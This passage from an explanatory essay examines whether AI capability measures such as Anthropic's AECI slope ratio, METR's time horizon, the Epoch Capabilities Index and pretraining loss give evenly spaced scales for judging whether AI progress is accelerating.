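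The choice between logit and probit scales matters here because most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview. A rise from 95% to 98% is 0.95 times as large as a rise from 50% to 73% on the logit scale, but 0.67 times as large on the probit scale. Switching from probit to logit would therefore enlarge the step at the top by about 40% relative to the step in the middle, and a gain measured mostly on nearly saturated tests would grow accordingly.

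### Why Anthropic did not blame AI for the bend

A steeper slope doesn't show what caused it. Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled its pace.

Anthropic's most direct argument was that it could trace the gains to particular advances made by human researchers. The people involved said in interviews that the AI models of the time had given them no significant help. The public can't check this because Anthropic kept the details secret for commercial and research reasons, though it told external reviewers more.

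Anthropic also pointed out that the bend reflects work done before Mythos Preview existed, so if AI had caused it, the cause would have been earlier models. The slope ratio therefore gives a late warning, because a model that greatly speeds up research will affect the ratio only once its successors have been trained and tested.

The third reason concerned the productivity of technical staff, who estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI (a geometric mean of widely varying answers). Anthropic argued that progress speeds up by much less than productivity because research also needs computing power, and that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger, or about 40-fold. In a simple model, the speedup in progress equals the productivity gain raised to a power ε. If a 40-fold gain is needed to double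 the pace, ε is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by only 1.3 times. The argument therefore depends on ε, which is hard to measure. If ε were 0.5, a fourfold gain would be enough to double the pace.

Anthropic followed up on early reports that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. It found that the contributions were real, but smaller than people first thought or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person specified. Anthropic acknowledged that checking only the positive reports introduces some selection bias.

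None of the four reasons relies on the AECI's units, so they remain useful evidence if the scale is uneven. The threshold is harder to separate from the scale. To apply "two years of progress in one", someone has to decide how much improvement at today's level equals two years of improvement at an earlier level. Anthropic can do this by counting AECI points, but that assumes each point represents the same amount of improvement.

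### What happened after Mythos Preview

Later models help show whether the bend was a lasting change of pace or a single jump. Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview. In the Opus 4.7 system card, Anthropic fitted a line of about 13.6 points a year to its leading models up to Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above this line, within the error bars, and Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it. At that rate, these leads equal about one month and five months of progress, respectively.

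In June 2026 Anthropic released a stronger model in two forms, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the latter with extra safeguards. Their *System Card* (2026) describes the model's capabilities in AI research as on the expected trendline. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, puts the Mythos models above the line fitted before Mythos Preview. The two descriptions agree if the "expected" trend already includes the jump at Mythos Preview.

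Opus 5 scored 162.1 on the AECI (95% confidence interval 158.0 to 167.3) and Mythos 5 scored 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4). On Anthropic's earlier chart, Opus 4.6 was at about 153 and Mythos Preview at about 161. Measuring the average pace from Opus 4.6 to each later model gives:

| Model | Date in 2026 | AECI | Points a year since Opus 4.6 | Compared with 13.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | about 161 | 48 | 3.5 times |
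| Mythos 5 | 9 June | 161.3 | 24 | 1.8 times |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | 162.1 | 20 | 1.4 times |

If the pace had stayed at double the old trend after Mythos Preview, the record would have reached about 169 by the time of Opus 5. A single jump followed by the old pace would have brought it to about 165. The actual score of 162.1 is closer to 165, and its interval excludes 169. This favours a jump over a lasting doubling of the pace. The comparison is rough because Anthropic refits the whole index each time, which shifts all the scores slightly, and because Mythos Preview's score is uncertain by several points.

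The scale might also have understated later progress. If few benchmarks were hard enough for Mythos Preview, there may have been too few to measure how much better its successors were. A shortage of hard tests can therefore make a jump look too large or the period after it look too flat, depending on how the curve behaves near 100%.

Anthropic's slope ratio did not fully reflect this flattening. Although Opus 5 had the highest estimate so far, the company treated it as a model that had not advanced the frontier and left the ratio unchanged. That choice was defensible, because Opus 5's lead over Mythos 5 was far too small to be statistically meaningful. But any fit that uses only record-setting models is biased after a large jump. Models that fail to beat the record add no points to the line, so the ratio stays high until someone sets a new record, however long that takes.

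Anthropic's card for Opus 5 also shows how much a single number can leave out. In a small experiment, models had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs on its first attempt and none on its second, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. Three runs are too few for a firm comparison, but Opus 5's 0.8-point AECI lead would not lead anyone to expect this result.

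### A separate index for cybersecurity

Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend on Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, which uses only cybersecurity benchmarks, compared with five months on Anthropic's general index. The larger lead fits the model's other results. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which a model has to reproduce known security flaws, Mythos Preview scored 83%, against 67% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's ratio therefore depends heavily on benchmark selection, since a general index with more security tests would have shown a sharper bend.

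A lead in months is easier to interpret than a slope ratio because readers don't need to know how much capability a point represents. But when a model has just set a record, no other model has reached its level, so researchers have to estimate the lead by extending the old trend line upwards, and the result depends on the scale. They can later measure the lead by counting the months until other developers reach the same scores, but that is too late to inform a decision about releasing the model.

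### What a slope ratio can support

A high slope ratio is a good reason to investigate. Unnecessary interviews and staff surveys are a much smaller problem than a missed acceleration, so a company can reasonably investigate every alarm even if more than half are false. A high ratio would be weak grounds for a more drastic step, such as halting development, because noise, a new mixture of benchmarks, a single jump or an uneven scale can each produce one.

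A low ratio is less reassuring than Anthropic suggests. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic argues that if overall progress has not accelerated, it can be reasonably sure that AI has not accelerated it. This inference fails if later units on the scale represent more progress than early ones, because real acceleration could then look like a straight line. Even on a perfect scale, AI's contribution could grow while the total pace stayed the same, if human research or the growth of computing power slowed and AI made up the difference.

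Anthropic based its assessment of Mythos Preview mainly on its staff's experience of using the model, not on the slope ratio. That evidence bears more directly on whether AI can automate research, and it doesn't depend on how any scale is spaced. But Anthropic admits that it is hard to show outsiders the basis for such a judgement, whereas anyone with the scores can recalculate a slope ratio.

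## Whether human working time gives an independent scale

Unlike the ECI, METR's time horizon uses a unit from outside the AI scores, which is human working time. A two-hour task takes a person twice as long as a one-hour task, regardless of how AI models do on either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, call this capability anchoring and compare it with an existing framework that does something similar for reading ability.

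"The horizon doubles every seven months" is a claim about hours of human working time and calendar dates, and it could be wrong. The argument that any rising curve can be made straight therefore doesn't undermine it. The claim that ability has risen steadily also requires each doubling of task length to be an equal step in ability, which human working time does not establish on its own.

### From single attempts to a doubling time

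Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks. The shortest 66, called software atomic actions (SWAA), are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Most of the others come from the HCAST collection and take a person between one minute and about 30 hours. A task's length, t, is usually the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who completed it. Each AI model attempted each task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a success or a failure.

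For each model, they found the curve of this form that best matched the results:

P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))

When t equals h, the part inside σ is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope α sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, the same equation gives the odds of success as

P/(1 − P) = (h/t)^α.

For a model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.86, the equation predicts success on 77% of 15-minute tasks, 64% of 30-minute tasks and 36% of two-hour tasks. The predicted success rate reaches 80% at 12 minutes, a fifth of the model's horizon, and that ratio was typical of the models in the original study. A newer model with the same slope and twice the horizon would have 1.8 times the odds of success on every task.

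The last step is to fit a straight line to log h against release date. Kwa and colleagues got a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the calculation with more models and a larger set of tasks. The long-run doubling time was 196 days on both the old and the new tasks, although METR kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Growth since 2023 has been faster, with a doubling time that Metavert reports as about 129 days. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also gives a doubling time of four months. It adds that some capabilities were still improving exponentially in METR's update of November 2026.

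People have attributed this line's straightness to each of the three choices that went into it: the S-shaped curve for each model, the logarithm of time, and the mix of task lengths.

### The S-shaped curve

In an online debate about METR's plot, one critic argued that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from the logistic curve. The critic had recovered the trend from each model's overall success rate, without looking at which tasks the model had solved.

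Two people replied with refits. A METR staff member replaced the logistic curve with a straight line in log time. Some of the fits were very bad and the error bars became huge, but the horizons still grew exponentially. Another participant estimated the success rate at each task length on a fine grid from tasks of similar length, without assuming a curve, and kept every length at which the rate could plausibly be 50%. The uncertainty grew a little and the trend stayed much the same. The critic then leaned towards thinking that the logistic curve didn't matter.

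The choice of curve matters little because success falls from nearly 100% to nearly 0% over some range of task lengths, and any reasonable method puts the 50% point near the middle of that range. A method that misplaces the point by a factor of two is off by one doubling, in a trend that covers more than a dozen doublings.

Individual estimates are less certain, especially for the newest models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tried eleven alternatives, including curves with thicker tails and several with no fixed formula. For Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress at the recent pace, and the 80% horizon varied by a factor of 2. Most of the alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, by up to 35%, and had less effect on older ones. This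 hardly alters the trend since 2019, but it can remove part of an apparent speed-up in the last year.

The logistic curve with one slope for all models best predicted results on withheld groups of tasks. A shared slope also makes the horizon easier to interpret. If slopes differ, one model can have the longer 50% horizon and another the longer 80% horizon. With a shared slope, the models' curves differ only by a horizontal shift when plotted against log time, and doubling a model's horizon multiplies its odds of success by the same factor for every model and task.

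### The logarithm of time

Another participant in the debate thought the logarithm was the more suspicious choice. If researchers assume that log time is the natural measure of competence, it seems circular to report that competence rises in a straight line on that scale.

The growth in hours isn't circular. Using log minutes instead of minutes changes the task length at which a model's success rate crosses 50% only through the shape of the fitted curve, which has little effect on the trend. The trend also didn't have to be exponential. METR compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic trends for models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than the other two. The critic who had started the debate suggested that the trend would have broken if new models had been no more accurate than old ones for several months.

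The objection holds against a different claim, that AI ability itself has grown at a steady rate. That claim requires deciding whether going from one minute to two is the same improvement as going from one hour to two. If equal differences in hours counted as equal improvements, the second step would be 60 times as large. The trend in hours is the same either way, so it can't be used to decide.

### The mix of task lengths

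The METR staff member who refitted the curves offered another explanation for the exponential. METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of length, so there are about as many between one and two minutes as between one and two hours. Models consistently do worse on longer tasks, and their raw scores, the share of all tasks they complete, have risen roughly linearly. Together, these produce an exponential trend in the horizon.

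Lewis also found that the logarithm of the horizon is nearly linear in raw score, with the score rising about 6 percentage points each time the horizon doubles. The range of task lengths is enough to account for that number. The tasks run from one second to 30 hours, which is 16.7 doublings. If they were spread evenly over those doublings and a model solved every task shorter than its horizon and none longer, each doubling would add 100/16.7, or 6.0, points.

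It would be easy to conclude that METR created the exponential by its choice of tasks. But the choice affects the raw score, not the horizon. Here are the scores that the same models would get on two imaginary test sets, again assuming that each solves every task up to its horizon:

| Horizon | Tasks spread evenly over log time, 1 second to 30 hours | Tasks spread evenly over hours, 0 to 30 |
|---|---|---|
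| 1 hour | 71% | 3% |
| 2 hours | 77% | 7% |
| 4 hours | 83% | 13% |
| 8 hours | 89% | 27% |
| 16 hours | 95% | 53% |

Raw scores rise in a straight line on one set and double on the other, while the horizons in the left column stay the same. This is an advantage of timing people, because a percentage depends on how many tasks of each length the designers included, and the horizon largely corrects for that. One of METR's researchers made a similar point in another discussion, saying that the tasks need to span many orders of magnitude but don't have to follow a logarithmic distribution exactly.

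The correction assumes that the tasks of each length are a fair sample, and long tasks are scarce. The original set had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that leading models crossed in 2025. Even with about 230 tasks, METR considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty. When it left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from a few machine-learning research tasks, including one that Opus 4.6 always completed and Opus 4.5 never had. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate because Opus 4.6 does well at optimisation generally.

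### What a literal reading implies

Lewis's main objection is to treating the hours as a proportional measure of ability. Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 has one of 719 minutes. If ability were proportional to the horizon, the 426-minute gain from this one version update would be a greater advance than all previous progress in AI, which took the horizon from zero to 293 minutes.

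The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, and at 80% reliability the same step is only about 40% as large as all the progress before it. But Lewis also finds that the step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 exceeds all the progress before it, and that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 30 times the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Changing the scale's zero or unit wouldn't change these ratios.

On a logarithmic axis, the gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 no longer looks larger than the whole gain from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5. METR estimates that GPT-2's horizon was roughly 0.5 to 3 seconds, which puts Opus 4.5 12 to 15 doublings above GPT-2. Opus 4.6 is only 1.3 doublings above Opus 4.5.

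Lewis suggests that the exponential comes from the people who were timed. Studies of how long people take to answer test questions find roughly log-normal times, with differences in ability acting as multipliers. Suppose that a person of ability a needs a time t for a task of difficulty d, where

log t = d − a.

Putting this into METR's equation gives

P(success) = σ(α(log h + a − d)).

This has the same form as the ECI's equation, with log h + a as the AI model's ability. If that ability rises at a constant rate, h grows exponentially. The exponential curve in hours then comes from how human working time grows with difficulty, and AI models have only moved steadily up the difficulty scale.

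The result depends on d being an evenly spaced measure of difficulty. The log-normal distribution of human times makes logarithms convenient for describing them, but it doesn't show that every tenfold increase in time is an equal increase in difficulty. Lewis relies partly on intuition here. Few people would say that a mathematics doctoral student is many thousands of times better at mathematics than a child learning multiplication, even if the child would need that many times longer to solve the student's problems.

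### Replies to the objection

In reply to a similar argument, a METR researcher said that doubling the horizon need not make a model feel twice as good. Someone working with the newer model has to step in half as often, but each time there is about twice as much code to understand, and the failure is more complicated. For tasks much longer than the horizon, the researcher guessed that a doubling might speed up the work by only about 1.2 times. This would explain why a doubling is less noticeable than some people expected, but it also means accepting that usefulness isn't proportional to the horizon.

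The researcher's other reply is that long tasks consist of shorter ones. Getting groceries, for example, means driving to the shop, shopping and driving back. If a task at each level of complexity contains three tasks from the level below, its length triples at each level, and the level is the logarithm of the length. This is a reason to expect steady progress through the levels to produce exponential growth in hours, so the reply supports Lewis's logarithmic axis more than it opposes it.

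A simple model, which the philosopher Toby Ord fitted to METR's data, makes the idea more precise. Suppose that a task has n steps and that a model fails at each with probability q, with no chance to recover. It completes the task with probability

P = (1 − q)^n.

At an error rate of 1% per step, success falls to 50% after 69 steps, compared with 138 steps at 0.5%. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, so an exponential trend in the horizon means that developers have been cutting the error rate by a constant factor each year. This progress is a straight line on the log-log scale, for the same reason as in the earlier example of random fatal errors.

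The step model can be checked because it predicts the shape of the success curve. Under the model, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 32%, of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found about 20%, and the figure for Opus 4.6 is about 10%. Errors in the task lengths explain some of the gap, since they make the measured curve too flat. When METR tried to correct for them, Opus 4.6's figure rose to about 17%. The remaining gap suggests that steps differ in difficulty or that models can recover from mistakes. Length in steps is still a plausible reason to prefer a logarithmic scale, but the simplest version of the step model doesn't fit the data.

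Some people would rather treat the horizon as a measure of economic value. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so a model that can do tasks twice as long might be worth twice as much. Lewis finds this reasonable but thinks horizon and value are only loosely linked. Horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, while METR's studies of software engineers found effects ranging from a 20% slowdown to a 20% speedup, the latter with many caveats.

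### Whether each multiple is an equal step

Nguyen and Fithian tested the logarithm directly, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They kept the logistic curve but replaced log t with a flexible rising function f:

log-odds of success = α_j − β·f(log₂ t)

Here α_j is the ability of model j, and β is a slope that all models share. If multiplying human time by a given factor always adds the same amount of difficulty for AI, f should be a straight line.

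The relationship between human working time and difficulty for AI was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are hardly any more difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On all twelve measures they tried, Nguyen and Fithian's version predicted withheld tasks better than METR's equation with a common slope. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For some of these, the new estimates fell outside METR's original 95% intervals.

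Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the abilities α_j without converting them to human time. Once shifted and rescaled, the abilities were almost identical to the logarithms of METR's published horizons, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons were. METR's straight line may therefore measure ability on the logistic scale better than it measures task length.

Human log time and ability estimated from AI results roughly agree over most of the range, though they could have disagreed badly. This gives the straight line moderate support. Birnbaum's criterion of scale convergence requires this kind of agreement. But the agreement doesn't show that either scale has equal intervals, because converting ability to odds and time to a power of hours would give two scales that agree just as well.

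### Whose minutes

Human working time also depends on whose work is timed. On a small set of problems from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Kwa and colleagues found that AI performance matched their trend when they used the contractors' times, but not the maintainers'.

If METR misjudged every task's time by the same factor, the slope of the trend would not change. For example, if every task really takes half as long as METR believes, every horizon halves and the line on a logarithmic axis moves down. If the factor grows with task length, the slope does change. Suppose METR times one-minute tasks correctly but overestimates 17-hour tasks by a factor of two. METR's scale would then show ten doublings between them when there are really nine, so the estimated doubling time would be about 10% too short.

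The same error matters more over a shorter period. A rise from one hour to 12 is 3.6 doublings, and a twofold error at the top would account for more than a quarter of them. METR mentions this danger in its January 2026 note on the limitations of the time horizon. Most of the longer tasks have only estimated human times, so a systematic error in the estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

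Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, whose task times are annotators' estimates. For models from 2024, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 104 days on METR's tasks. The annotators had underestimated how long contractors need for the easiest problems, which lowered the horizons of weaker models and made the trend line too steep.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's timed workers were unusually fast or slow. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could change if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger workers, but testing for this bias requires data that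 METR has not released.

Human time also has to predict which tasks are difficult for AI models. It does so well on METR's software tasks, where the correlation between log time and models' average success rate was 0.91, although leaving out the SWAA tasks reduces the share of variation explained from 83% to about 51%. But METR found only a weak relation for questions about videos, and OpenAI found no correlation between the price of freelance programming jobs, a rough stand-in for hours of work, and a model's success at them. Even where the relation holds, horizons differ greatly between fields. Those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. An hour of human work therefore does not represent the same level of AI ability in every field.

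### Agreement with the Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI was built without human times, so its agreement with the horizon looks like independent support. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models that had both measures to find the relation

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58),

where C is capability on their original scale. They kept the other models for checking it. The formula gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4, which matches Nguyen and Fithian's figure, and about three hours for GPT-5, against METR's 2 hours 17 minutes.

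The R² of 0.85 was higher than for most single benchmarks. Logits of scores on GPQA Diamond gave 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. Newer models tend to be better at everything, though, so any two measures that rise over time will correlate. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistical consultant's analysis, found an even closer fit for Anthropic's own models, with an R² above 0.99, and forecast a time horizon of 40.3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR couldn't test that forecast properly, because its longest task took 30 hours and few took more than 16.

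A stable relation between ECI and the time horizon lets forecasters convert one into the other, which they could not do if the two measures only ranked models in the same order. It also links the spacing of the two scales. If ECI points are equal steps in ability, then doublings of the horizon are too, at least approximately, and equal increases in hours are not.

But the relation can't show which of them is. A new index, K = exp(3.69C), would rank all models in the same order as the ECI, and the horizon in minutes would be 0.010 × K. The R² of 0.85 is evidence for the curve that connects the measures, and that curve is the same whether a forecaster pairs hours with K or log hours with ECI points.

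### A seam between easy and hard tasks

Agreement between the two measures would also be misleading if they shared a fault. Lewis suspects that both trend lines changed slope in 2024 because of the transition from easier to harder tests.

METR's two task sets meet at one minute, where SWAA ends and HCAST begins. Longer tasks may require many small steps in a row, which magnifies small differences between models. If a task requires ten steps, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 95% raises the success rate for the whole task from 35% to 60%. HCAST would then separate models more sharply than SWAA. If models improved at a constant rate, their measured progress would be slower on the short tasks than on the long ones, and a single curve fitted across both sets would show a speed-up.

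Some results fit this account. Raw scores on METR's tasks start to rise faster at about 25%, roughly where models finish the SWAA tasks. Kwa and colleagues also saw a jump in success rates at the one-minute boundary. METR found that doing better on easy tasks can lower a model's estimated time horizon. When it counted all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9.

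Lewis attributes the shorter horizon to the different slopes of the two sets of tasks. Removing failures on short tasks lets the curve follow the steeper decline in success on long ones. METR's explanation is simpler: a logistic curve gives almost no chance of failure on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted curve too flat. Both explanations predict a steeper curve and a shorter horizon once those failures are removed, so the experiment can't distinguish them.

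Leaving out SWAA is a better test, because the seam between SWAA and the other tasks can't affect a trend measured without SWAA. Kwa and colleagues did this for models released from 2023 onwards. The horizon doubled about every six months over the whole period, but about every three months for 2024 models alone. The faster pace in 2024 appears even without SWAA, which is evidence that the seam isn't its only cause. That evidence is weak, since only two of the models were from 2023. Removing SWAA also doesn't make the scale fully even, because Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes lies entirely within HCAST.

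### What METR claims, and longer tasks

METR's limitations note makes a narrower claim than many readers of the plot do. Its writer, a main author on the original paper, stands by the long-run slope, in which the horizon on software and research tasks doubles every six to seven months. The writer considers that slope, and the date around 2030 when a straight line reaches one month of work, the paper's most important numbers. The writer also warns against reading much into any single model's horizon, and says that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work AI can automate.

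By early 2026, the tasks were nearly too easy to measure the leading models. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours in February, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) took this as a sign that the forecast had been too cautious, but noted that the tasks could barely measure differences between models at that level.

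*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, covers abilities that matter for AI research. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America, models did worse where success depends on judgement than at coding. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

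Longer tasks extend the trend line, but their human working times are less certain. METR found that 80% of its experts' estimates of task length were within a factor of four of the true value, a much larger error than for tasks that several people had completed. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the nearly straight relation between log time and AI difficulty should continue beyond the present range. With new tasks, the relation could flatten again or become steep.

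The definition of a very long task is also less clear. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because that work can be split up. Its tasks are self-contained, but most work that takes someone months involves other people. According to METR's limitations note, the present tasks can't show whether a model with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone or would need the usual feedback from a manager.

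The logarithm of time may eventually stop being a good measure of ability. A system that could do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. If a finite improvement in ability were enough to get there, the horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially, even if ability rose steadily. The AI Futures timelines model allows for this with a parameter for how much easier or harder each further doubling of the horizon becomes. There is little data for estimating this parameter, and changing it moves the model's forecast for the first AI that can automate coding from 2028 to 2050.

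## Whether prediction loss or training compute gives an independent scale

Unlike the time horizon, which depends on which people researchers time, pretraining loss and training compute do not depend on people. Pretraining loss is a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, and training compute is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers can measure both without running a benchmark or assuming a link function, so a trend line plotted against either might be better grounded than one plotted against the calendar. Researchers first argued about this when they plotted benchmark scores against model size and saw sudden jumps.

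### Jumps that came from the marking rule

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which large language models had and small ones lacked. On some arithmetic tasks, for example, scores stayed near zero as models grew and then rose steeply. This worried forecasters because they couldn't have predicted the rise from the small models' scores.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the marking rule had produced many of these jumps. Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Suppose a correct answer has L tokens, the model gets each one right with probability p, and its errors are independent. The chance that the whole answer is right is then p^L:

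| Chance of each token being right | 5-token answer | 10-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 17% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |

The chance of getting each token right rises by 10 points from each model to the next. But on a test of 100 ten-token questions, the first two models would probably score zero and the last would score about 35%.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on arithmetic problems with GPT-3 models of different sizes. When only a fully correct answer counted, accuracy rose sharply with size. When they counted how many tokens would have to change to make each answer right, the same models improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the small models got some answers fully right. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, both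 all-or-nothing. Schaeffer and colleagues also made image-processing networks that improved gradually seem to gain an ability suddenly, by counting only reconstructions better than a fixed cutoff.

Critics replied that people usually care about the whole answer. A sum with four of its five digits right is still wrong, so a steep rise in fully correct answers matters whatever its cause. Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models of several sizes on the same body of text. On some tests, scores stayed at the level of guessing until pretraining loss fell below a certain value, even under continuous metrics. Models with the same loss also did about equally well, whatever their size.

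A metric can therefore create a kink as well as a straight line. The formula p^L is smooth, but a test with a limited number of questions rounds very small success rates down to zero, so a chart of a few models shows a flat stretch followed by a climb. If errors are independent, taking logarithms undoes the effect, because ln(p^L) = L·ln p, and −ln p is the model's loss on those tokens. This is one reason to regard loss as more basic than a pass rate.

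### Ability against training compute

Replacing the date with compute on the horizontal axis does not by itself answer the sceptic, because the proof that any rising series can be straightened by some transform does not depend on t being time.

Training compute helps if it provides a second test of the same ability scale, which is whether scores that rise in a straight line over time also do so against the logarithm of compute. Leading models can't provide this test if their compute has grown by a constant factor each year, because the logarithm of compute then also rises in a straight line over time, and any scores that are straight against one will be straight against the other. Models of different sizes released together are more informative, because they share a release date and the developer chose their sizes before anyone saw the scores.

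Meta's Llama models come in families of different sizes. The largest Llama 2 model has ten times as many parameters as the smallest and was trained on the same amount of text, so its training took about ten times the compute. A straight line fits any two points on any scale, so at least a third size is needed to test whether the relation between compute and capability is straight.

Ho and colleagues reportedly found slopes of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12 capability units per unit of log compute within three Llama families. If better training methods have the same effect as multiplying compute by a constant, a newer family's curve is the older one's curve shifted sideways along the log-compute axis, and an evenly spaced ability scale should turn both into straight lines with the same slope. The lowest slope is 40% below the highest, but a Llama family has only a handful of sizes, so the difference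 could come from errors in one or two capability estimates. It could also mean that the ability scale is uneven, or that one family gained less from extra compute.

Even perfectly parallel lines would not settle whether progress is linear or exponential. If capability is C = log F + s, where F is compute and s reflects the quality of the training method, then on an exponential scale ability is e^C = F·e^s, which is a straight line against compute itself. The evidence would favour whichever ability scale matches the forecaster's choice of horizontal axis.

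Compute is also a poor fixed scale because developers get more from it each year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models that combined each year's published methods with each year's public text datasets. From 2019 to 2025, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, reaching the same result in 2025 took about 1/44 of the compute it took in 2019. These runs used at most 10^19 FLOP, millions of times less than the largest commercial runs, where the gains may differ.

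The leading developers seem to have seen a similar shift. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's figures, the company's chief architect Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP each, often far less. These included models that advanced the frontier. A chart of ability against raw compute would mix the effects of larger training runs and better methods.

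### What a unit of loss measures

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how to calculate loss. The model sees the first three words, and the tester looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate" as the next token. The tester does this for every token in a text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. If a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 80%, 40% and 20%, the negative logarithms are 0.22, 0.92 and 1.61, and the loss is 0.92. A model that gave every correct token 40% would have the same loss. The exponential of the loss is called the perplexity. Here it is 2.5, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.5 equally likely tokens.

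Loss has a precise meaning for data compression. A model with a loss of 0.92 can in principle store text in about 1.3 bits per token, and lowering the loss by 0.1 saves the same number of bits per token whatever the starting loss. For this purpose, loss is a ratio scale with a true zero. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that loss also tracks intelligence. In his view, AI developers mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large amount of data.

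Loss also appears in a law that connects it to compute. With a fixed training method, it falls roughly as

loss = E + A·F^(−α),

where F is compute, A and α are fitted constants, and E is the part of the text that no model could predict. On logarithmic axes, the loss above E is a straight line against compute. Developers use such laws to predict the loss of a large training run from small ones, which is a serious test because the run can miss the prediction. Benchmark indexes have no comparable law. In this respect, loss is closer to temperature than the ECI is.

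But the scaling law has no term for ability. Gregory Lewis compares prediction loss to human reaction time, which is related to intelligence but not in a straight line. Pachocki links particular losses to particular abilities. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), he puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, says that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, replied that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which losses (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). If Yudkowsky is right, researchers matched the earlier abilities to losses after those abilities had appeared, and only the forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 can test the connection.

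The choice of scale returns as soon as someone asks whether one fall in loss was a bigger advance than another. Four reasonable scales give different answers for the same three models:

| Scale | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the 0.76 model | Second step ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.21 | 0.35 | 1.7 |
| Loss | 0.08 | 0.15 | 1.9 |
| Logarithm of loss | 0.08 | 0.18 | 2.1 |
| Logarithm of loss above 0.6 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 2.9 |

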